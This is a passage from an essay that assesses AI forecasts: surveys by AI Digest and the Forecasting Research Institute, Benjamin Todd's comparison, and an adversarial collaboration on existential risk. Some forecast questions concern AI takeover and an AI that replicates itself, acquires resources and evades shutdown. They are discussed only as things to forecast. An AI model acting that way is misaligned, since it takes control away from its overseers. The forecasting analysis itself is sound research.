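The quantity is still hard to measure. In one survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI doubled their programming speed, and in April 2026 their average estimate was a factor of four. A later METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. METR's earlier trial had shown that programmers judge their own speed-up badly. AI Futures Project said in a comment that it wished for better estimates. The best evidence for the mechanism is still METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use had roughly doubled Anthropic's pace of improvement.

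Even a doubling would support only the early steps in the scenario. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* accepted nearly everything up to the end of 2026 but expected the scenario to go wrong at Agent-2, where AI research stops needing people. Nobody has observed a company passing that point or measured how fast capabilities grow afterwards. Newman thought the rival theories would make similar predictions until AI was far more general than it is now. Lifland expected useful evidence before then, but he worried that people would not change their minds without an unmistakable sign.

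## Surveys and panels of 2025 and 2026

A few months before the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027*, the website AI Digest surveyed several hundred people whose outlook was similar to the scenario's, collecting their numerical forecasts of what AI would do in 2025. Epoch AI later analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so they were self-selected. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some respondents had serious forecasting credentials. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote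 the biology-based forecast that Yudkowsky criticized, came third. But the survey had no separate group of superforecasters, so it mainly tests the forecasts of people who share one worldview.

### Benchmark scores

| Benchmark | Best score when people answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, on which human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
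| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (problems from hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |

The starting scores include OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 while the survey was open. This matters most for FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates answers given before the announcement from later ones. The median of the earlier answers was below 24%, so that forecast for the end of 2025 was too low before the year began. People who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers, so the near-perfect median of 40% depended heavily on the announcement.

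The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher. Epoch AI first used an OSWorld result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast error from about 6 percentage points to nearly 13.

The biggest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some forecasters said the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the existing scores. Others made the forecast worse by theorizing about companies' incentives. They thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because evidence that a model is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

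The respondents forecast a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which proved too high. They reasoned that programming suits reasoning models, that companies train specifically for this test, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks all three arguments were sound and can't fully explain the shortfall. But 88% was a demanding forecast, since the many models Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the problems.

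### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

One reason is that the errors ran in both directions, so anyone who forecast high scores across the board did better on Cybench and OSWorld but worse on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison also covers a narrow range of opinion. Half the respondents expected human-level machines after 2030, but four-fifths of them expected such machines by 2040. The survey therefore can't show how well a sceptic such as Marcus would have done.

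Even a wider range of respondents might not have resolved much, because people can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about how AI will progress. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects it to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how closely high scores track progress towards human-level AI. If both predict a score of 40% on FrontierMath, the result can't show which of them is right. Testing their theories would require a question on which they predict different answers, such as how much of a real job a system with that score can do.

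### Revenue, risk and public concern

Respondents did worse on the survey's questions about the world outside benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, while the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

An outdated starting figure explains some of the underestimate. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Starting from $6.4 billion, that growth would give at most $19.2 billion, which closes less than a quarter of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The main error was the growth rate, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

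Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual figure was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4%. Some who gave the highest forecasts thought job losses and worries about AI safety would alarm the public. People who expected fast progress therefore underestimated sales but overestimated public concern about technology.

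The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly supports him but that revenue may be an exception, because it grew faster than either group expected.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median chance given for a rise was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians average 0.515 on the original Brier score, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. OpenAI sets the ratings itself, so respondents were partly forecasting the company's judgement. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

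The 30% forecast was low partly because a model could meet OpenAI's definition in two ways, either by helping an expert invent a new kind of threat or by giving enough help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI agrees, but GPT-5.2 seems to have done the second.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The AI Digest survey collected forecasts from one community about one year. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. The institute asks the same people new questions every month, and the panel is due to continue through 2028. At its launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

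This is a better sample of experts than the 2022 tournament had. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, mostly at leading universities, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Still, more than half of the experts are economists or policy specialists, who may know little about how models are trained.

Knowing the technology well seems to have made little difference to the expert groups' median forecasts. The institute made 408 comparisons between the groups and found statistically significant differences in 32. Chance alone would produce about 20.

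Members of the same group often disagree much more. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. The top quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less.

### The programming benchmark

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

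The apparent five years of progress in weeks comes from a test with only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader pointed out that the four leading models before it had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 solved only two that none of them had.

A score of 33% on 15 problems is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 58%. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time. The problems also change over time, and the question counts the best score by any model, so each new set gives the leading models another chance at an easy set. The median forecast was still too low, because the question asked about the best score, not underlying ability. But the result is weaker evidence of a sudden advance than "2030's score in 2025" suggests.

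A quarter of the superforecasters were more optimistic than the median, expecting at least 60% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the people who were most accurate on questions like this and see what else they believe, which would be more useful than another comparison of group medians.

### When superforecasters expected faster progress

In most LEAP waves, experts and superforecasters have given similar forecasts, and where they differed, the experts have usually expected more progress. In the April and May 2026 wave, however, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected this by 2030, and the public by 2037.

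When the survey opened on 20 April, METR's best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours would take about 2.4 more doublings. At 207 days per doubling, the slowest of METR's trends, AI would get there in September 2027, and at 131 days it would get there in March 2027. The experts' date implies a doubling time of at least 18 months, and the superforecasters' date implies one between 8 and 13 months. METR fitted its trends to 50% horizons rather than 80% ones, so the projected dates are approximate, but both groups expected growth to slow.

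Superforecasters and experts forecast almost the same horizon for the end of 2026, at 3.5 and 3.4 hours respectively. To grow from 1.5 hours to 3.5 by then, the horizon would have to double about every 209 days. That rate almost exactly matches the long-run trend, which had already given figures far too low for 2025. The 131-day trend gives 5.8 hours for the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

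The panelists may have doubted the measurement as well as the technology. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon. If that ratio held, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks could then measure. Someone who expected the ability in 2027 could reasonably have forecast that METR would not confirm it until later.

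The superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's importance more than the experts did. LEAP asked panelists in 2025 and again in 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap between the two groups.

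### The panel's dates for AGI

Superforecasters also predicted slightly earlier dates for AGI, under an unusually demanding definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The question resolves only if more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists.

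The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote these dates without the condition that AGI comes at all. An 80% chance of AGI this century, combined with a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050. The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median probability and the median date may come from different panelists.

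The AI Digest respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2030, using a definition at least as strict as the panel's. The panel's 50% date was about twenty years later, and the two groups can't both be well informed about the long run.

### The scenario question

LEAP's most controversial question came in its first wave. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists then estimated what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, and the institute at first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

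Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario should answer 23%, even if she is also certain that AI will progress slowly. Or suppose she thinks there is a 51% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone would choose "rapid", and otherwise expects so little progress that nobody would. The average share she expects is 51%, but the most likely share is 100%, so two people with the same beliefs could give very different answers depending on how they read the question.

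The critics also found the slow scenario surprisingly fast. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose. One of the report's researchers replied that "best match" covers slower progress too. That is true, but the 28% therefore combines people who expect steady improvement with people who expect a stall, and readers most need to distinguish between those views.

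By early December 2025 the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It kept the question, arguing that panelists can be rewarded for correctly predicting other people's answers.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a related complaint about a later wave, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting test. It argues that the institute's short summary left out qualifications in the full report. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest in the answer, but its advice to read the survey question before quoting the number is sound.

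### A biology forecast that was already out of date

In a separate 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and top forecasters when AI would reach a particular biology capability. They predicted about 2030, but AI had already reached it. Epoch AI described both groups as drastically underestimating how much AI could help.

This was a mistake about the present. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar one when they missed Minerva's MATH score, though theirs was more understandable because Google had only just published it. Neither good calibration nor knowledge of biology protects a forecaster who starts from the wrong facts about AI. Following AI more closely didn't fully solve the problem either, as the AI Digest respondents' 30% forecast on dangerous weapons shows.

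Readers can easily check for this error before deferring to somebody's date for a capability by asking what that person thinks the best current system can do. If the answer is a year out of date, the forecast is too.

### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 article, which found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress, ranked superforecasters and the public as the least accurate forecasters. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd thought company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

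Many of his figures come from LEAP, which he joined in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above each group's average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panelists), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
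| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench figure is higher than the 33% that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for GPT-5.2, perhaps because the two figures are for different sets of problems.

Todd counted three of his forecasts as inside his stated ranges and two as much too low. He gives two reasons for the low forecasts. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the faster trend and the older one, and the faster trend continued. Second, he treated a gain of two percentage points as the same amount of progress at any starting score. The odds of success roughly double when a score rises from 2% to 4%, and also when it rises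 from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first gain and predicts a rise from 10% to 12% is unintentionally assuming a sharp slowdown.

Most LEAP panelists forecast a FrontierMath score below Todd's 32% for the end of 2026, while the median AI Digest respondent, answering months earlier, forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Unless the two surveys counted scores very differently, the AI Digest respondents, who were self-selected enthusiasts, forecast this benchmark much better than LEAP's panel of prominent experts and superforecasters. Both groups had o3's score of 24% available when they answered.

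### Whether Todd chose fair tests

Todd scored several forecasts for the end of 2026 with two months of the year left. This favours his conclusion, because the best result so far can only rise. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as somebody beats it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until its date arrives. Suppose a panel's medians are perfectly judged, so that half of the final results will be above them and half below. In October, a reviewer might find that a third of the results had already passed the median and that none had definitely fallen short. A list of the settled cases would then show the panel underestimating progress every time.

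Todd partly avoids this by including forecasts that are still open, such as his own median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, which may be too high. Early scoring also can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath. But it makes his list an unreliable basis for estimating the share of forecasts that were too low.

The ranking of groups has a different weakness. When nearly every result comes in high, it favors whoever named the biggest number, whether they understood the technology or just gave big numbers. Telling these apart requires questions on which the results came in low. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most forecasters expected. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts were too high for public concern and SWE-bench Verified. The AI Futures Project itself found that *AI 2027*, which Todd rates as one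 of the most accurate forecasts, predicted faster progress than has occurred on most capability measures. Its revenue forecast was too low, at $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, and Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

The choice of measures affects how forecasts score as much as the choice of dates does. Someone who scored them only on the OpenAI data that Naam used would conclude that the optimists had predicted too much. Todd's list leans towards benchmarks and revenue, the two areas where AI has done best.

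In LEAP's spring 2026 wave, superforecasters predicted a slightly longer time horizon than experts did and were slightly more accurate, so they did not come last on everything. Todd's overall ranking is probably right for forecasts made in 2025, when superforecasters usually gave lower forecasts than experts, but it may not hold for later forecasts.

### Mathematics

The largest errors were in mathematics. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those of the Millennium Prize, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had not formally validated the solution when Todd wrote, and he noted that validation could take years.

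A second claim followed in November. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another problem on the list. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Because a computer can check the proof, readers don't have to trust the company as much, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

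If either result stands, the researchers' median was 28 years too late. The LEAP experts' 60% chance by 2040 will count as a reasonable forecast, but that scoring is generous because they would get the same score whether the event happened in 2026 or 2039. Todd had put the chance by December 2027 at 7%, which he later called "woefully off". He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

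Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. Marcus, a sceptic, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was more clearly wrong here than in most of the cases on his yearly lists, because the two men disagreed in advance about a specific and surprising event.

Judging such claims can be hard even for the person who made the prediction. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs, the writer decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous after looking at the details.

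### Company leaders

Todd's most surprising suggestion is that readers would have predicted progress quite well by taking whatever company leaders expected within six months and assuming it would take six to eighteen months.

That allowance multiplies the leaders' waiting time by anything from one to three. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, highlights Anthropic's official forecast to the US government in March 2025. The company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Todd's rule would extend this to as late as 2030. The recent proofs may already meet the standard in mathematics, but Anthropic's definition also covers biology, engineering and most other fields.

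Todd's rule is forgiving. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would outdo any individual human by about the end of 2025, and it did not. He had allowed about 20 months, and the rule triples that, so his forecast stays open until April 2029.

Company leaders do much worse on a stricter count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by mid-August 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders: Musk's, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was Hinton's about radiologists, and the only correct prediction was of the olympiad gold medal. But the site is anonymous and deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be wrong than a leader's ordinary statements.

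The two assessments are more compatible than they seem, because they apply different standards. A forecast that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger, but Todd would consider it nearly right. Which standard to use depends on the decision. An investor who bought shares expecting agents to arrive in 2025 needed the right year. A government preparing for a change that could come at any time this decade may care more that the leaders were wrong by months when other people were wrong by decades.

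The leaders of AI companies also disagree with each other. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected something he could reasonably call AGI in perhaps five to ten years, while Anthropic expected powerful AI in less than two. Unlike outsiders, these leaders see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, but they also raise money based on their predictions. Todd's evidence suggests that over the past 18 months their knowledge improved their forecasts more than their bias distorted them. His rule describes forecasts a few months ahead, and nobody has shown that the same correction works for AGI.

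### Forecasts in November 2026

Some individual forecasters have changed their forecasts a lot since LEAP's spring wave. In *AI #194*, the blogger thezvi writes that many people shortened their timelines considerably after METR's November report on the pace of AI research. Kokotajlo now expects, as his baseline, that AI research will accelerate explosively in 2027, and Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". The blogger thinks many of them have changed their forecasts too much.

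He also expects critics to declare all these forecasters discredited if 2027 passes normally, but argues that the forecasters should lose only some credibility. The logarithmic score supports him. If one person gives an event in 2027 a 40% chance and another gives it 5%, the score favours the second person by about 1.6 to 1 if the event doesn't happen, and the first by 8 to 1 if it does.

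## Whether short-run accuracy supports long-run claims

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so people often judge it by the forecaster's record on questions that have already resolved. In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, for example, the median expert expected an AI to win olympiad gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. It happened in 2025, so the experts were closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts' better record on AI tests does not necessarily make their 3% more believable.

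But a result supports a long-run claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose Ana thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe and Ben thinks it won't. Ana gave a 60% chance that AI would reach a benchmark score, Ben gave 30%, and AI reached it. The result favours Ana's forecast by 2 to 1. Ana believes that AI will improve quickly and that very capable AI will be dangerous. Cara agrees with Ana about speed, so she also said 60%, but she agrees with Ben about danger. The result can't favour Ana over Cara because they gave it the same probability. It supports their shared view about speed and is hardly evidence about danger.

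Short-run accuracy better supports claims about AGI dates, because these depend directly on the speed of progress. But the AI Digest respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast 2025 benchmark scores no better than respondents who expected such machines later.

### What the tournament could detect

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the tournament's more accurate participants were more or less worried about long-run risks than the others. For each risk, the correlation between short-run accuracy and the estimated danger was close to zero and not statistically significant.

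The test could have missed a modest link. About 110 of the 169 participants stayed to the end, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.19 to be significant. Scores on 38 questions also partly reflect luck, which weakens any correlation. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16.

Mixing subjects could also have hidden a link between accuracy and worry about AI. People who expected rapid technological progress tended to do better on the AI questions and worse on those about carbon capture and hydrogen. If those people also worried more about AI, their good and bad results would partly cancel out in an overall score. Using only the AI questions would avoid this but leave a handful of closely related results, too few to measure anyone's skill.

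Even a strong correlation would only have shown what accurate short-run forecasters believe about 2100. Testing whether their accuracy extends that far would require comparing their long-run forecasts with what happened. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, which will at least let researchers compare forecasts made two or three years ahead with those made eight years ahead.

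### A search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. They brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to find questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates for 2100.

The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 when they took part in the tournament. The researchers expected the 11 members of the concerned group to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned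 group's members, and several had strong public forecasting records.

The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the two groups' estimates don't represent superforecasters and experts in general. The study is still useful because it shows what people with opposite views think would count as evidence.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and met in pairs every two weeks to summarise each other's views. By the end, each group could list the other's main arguments fairly accurately. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the reaction of governments and the public to AI rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

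Participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for questions and turned the most promising into forecasts. The table shows five of them, with each group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if the answer to the question is yes and if it is no. All but the first are "flash" forecasts, on which people spent about ten minutes.

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / sceptical) | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptical group's risk estimate if yes / if no |
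|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median tournament superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
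| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The medians in the same row can come from different people, so they aren't always consistent with each other. The researchers also calculated the "if no" figures from participants' other answers instead of asking for them.

### Why the best question closes so little of the gap

The METR question reduced disagreement the most. The researchers illustrate this with a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

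Yael thought a yes was 31.5% likely. A yes would raise her estimate to 30.5%, and a no would lower it to 19.4%. Blake thought a yes was 15% likely, and neither answer would change his estimate by more than a few hundredths of a point. A yes would widen the gap between them to about 30 points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The researchers combined the two forecasts of the answer into a 22% chance of yes, which gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about 1 point less than before. On the researchers' own measure, which compares probabilities on a logarithmic scale, the reduction is 1.2 points, or about 5% of the disagreement.

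Even this small reduction depends on whose forecast of the answer we use. If Yael is right that a yes is 31.5% likely, the expected gap doesn't shrink, because her possible increases and decreases balance. If Blake is right, it shrinks by 1.8 points.

The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far they could expect to move. A consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by their likelihood. Someone who says 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later say 1% or more. The small expected changes follow partly from this limit and are not evidence that the sceptics would ignore surprising news.

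The participants found no question whose answer would close nearly the whole gap between the groups, because they disagreed about what events by 2030 would mean as well as whether they would happen. If METR did find the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, compared with 25% for the concerned group. A single question could have closed nearly all of the gap if the groups had disagreed mainly about what would happen by 2030. Suppose both agreed that extremely rapid economic growth would almost certainly lead to catastrophe, and that there was little danger without it. If one side thought such growth 44% likely and the other 1%, learning whether it happened would leave them with almost the same estimate.

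Economic growth is an even clearer example. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four expected no effect. Some saw it as evidence that people can control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI is coming. A group that correctly predicted an AI boom would deserve credit for that forecast, but its own members disagreed about whether the boom should make people more worried about catastrophe.

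The evidence available by 2030 could still change the gap more than the study suggests. The study tested one question at a time, and several surprising answers together could move people much further. People may also be poor at predicting how they will react. The concerned group's median fell by 5 points over two months of 2023, but according to the table, about seven and a half more years without the dangerous abilities would lower it by about 2.

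### The differences of outlook

Despite their different headline numbers, the two groups agreed on some long-run questions. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned group). They also gave similar chances (30% for the sceptics, 40% for the concerned group) that within a thousand years AI would do something terrible, such as causing extinction, halving the population or making most people miserable. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over later centuries.

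The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. They also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. The sceptics' median rose to 1% when the question changed to the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, but the concerned group's was 32%. The difficulty of killing the last survivors therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

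Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, including the extinction of large mammals on most continents. We can't tell from either forecasting record which of these reference classes to use. The concerned group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

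The groups even disagreed about whom to defer to. Each group found it most informative when people like themselves changed their minds. If respected alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend) became much less worried, the concerned group's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

Many of the sceptics were still worried about AI. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

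### The answers so far

Most of the collaboration's questions have a 2030 deadline. Some could resolve as yes before then, but none of these can resolve as no until the deadline passes. The METR question is particularly demanding because an evaluator must conclude that models have all three abilities outside the laboratory.

The mathematics question may be the closest to resolving yes. If the proofs that AI companies announced in 2026 hold up and meet the question's exact terms, the result will favour the sceptics by 2 to 1, because they put the chance of a yes at 20% and the concerned group put it at 10%. Anyone who simply trusts whichever group was right about AI progress would then have to move towards the sceptics' lower estimate of catastrophe. It would be strange to worry less for this reason, since the sceptics would have been right by expecting more capable AI. Both groups considered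 the question almost irrelevant.

By November 2026, Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers on the list, saw a material risk of an AI takeover within a year. That makes it less likely that three of the five will halve their estimates. If they don't, the concerned group's median would rise to about 32% while the sceptics' stayed the same, widening the gap between the groups.

The Forecasting Research Institute has left open how much the results in 2030 should affect trust in either group's forecast for 2100.

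### METR's pilot survey

In August 2025 METR published a smaller study with the Forecasting Research Institute that separated two steps in the argument about AI risk. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated how likely automated research was to make AI progress at least three times faster, and then what that acceleration would do to society.

The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the effects of more computation and better methods. If a new model uses twice as much computation as an older one, and its methods need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as a threefold acceleration if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018.

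| Forecast | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | above 18% | below 0.5% |

On the first step, most of the gap between superforecasters and experts closed when they assumed an observable result, that AI would beat people at month-long research projects. Superforecasters more than doubled their estimate, and the difference between the medians fell from 12 points to 2.5. The experts' estimate hardly changed, perhaps because many of them already expected such a result. Both groups thought they would learn little from good scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, since many expected AI to surpass human scores there by 2027.

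The groups remained far apart on the second step, although both considered the extreme events more likely if AI progress accelerated threefold or even tenfold. These events included world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed about whether it implied AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such large effects.

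This fits the adversarial collaboration's results, but 18 people are too few to establish much. Even if the eight experts were a random sample, a 93% confidence interval for the median of all such experts would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. On some questions participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two different recruits could have changed a median a lot. The experts also weren't a random sample, because METR invited them for their experience of AI research or AI forecasting. Only one had a doctorate in computer science. METR itself calls the results suggestive.

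### Theory where nobody can check it

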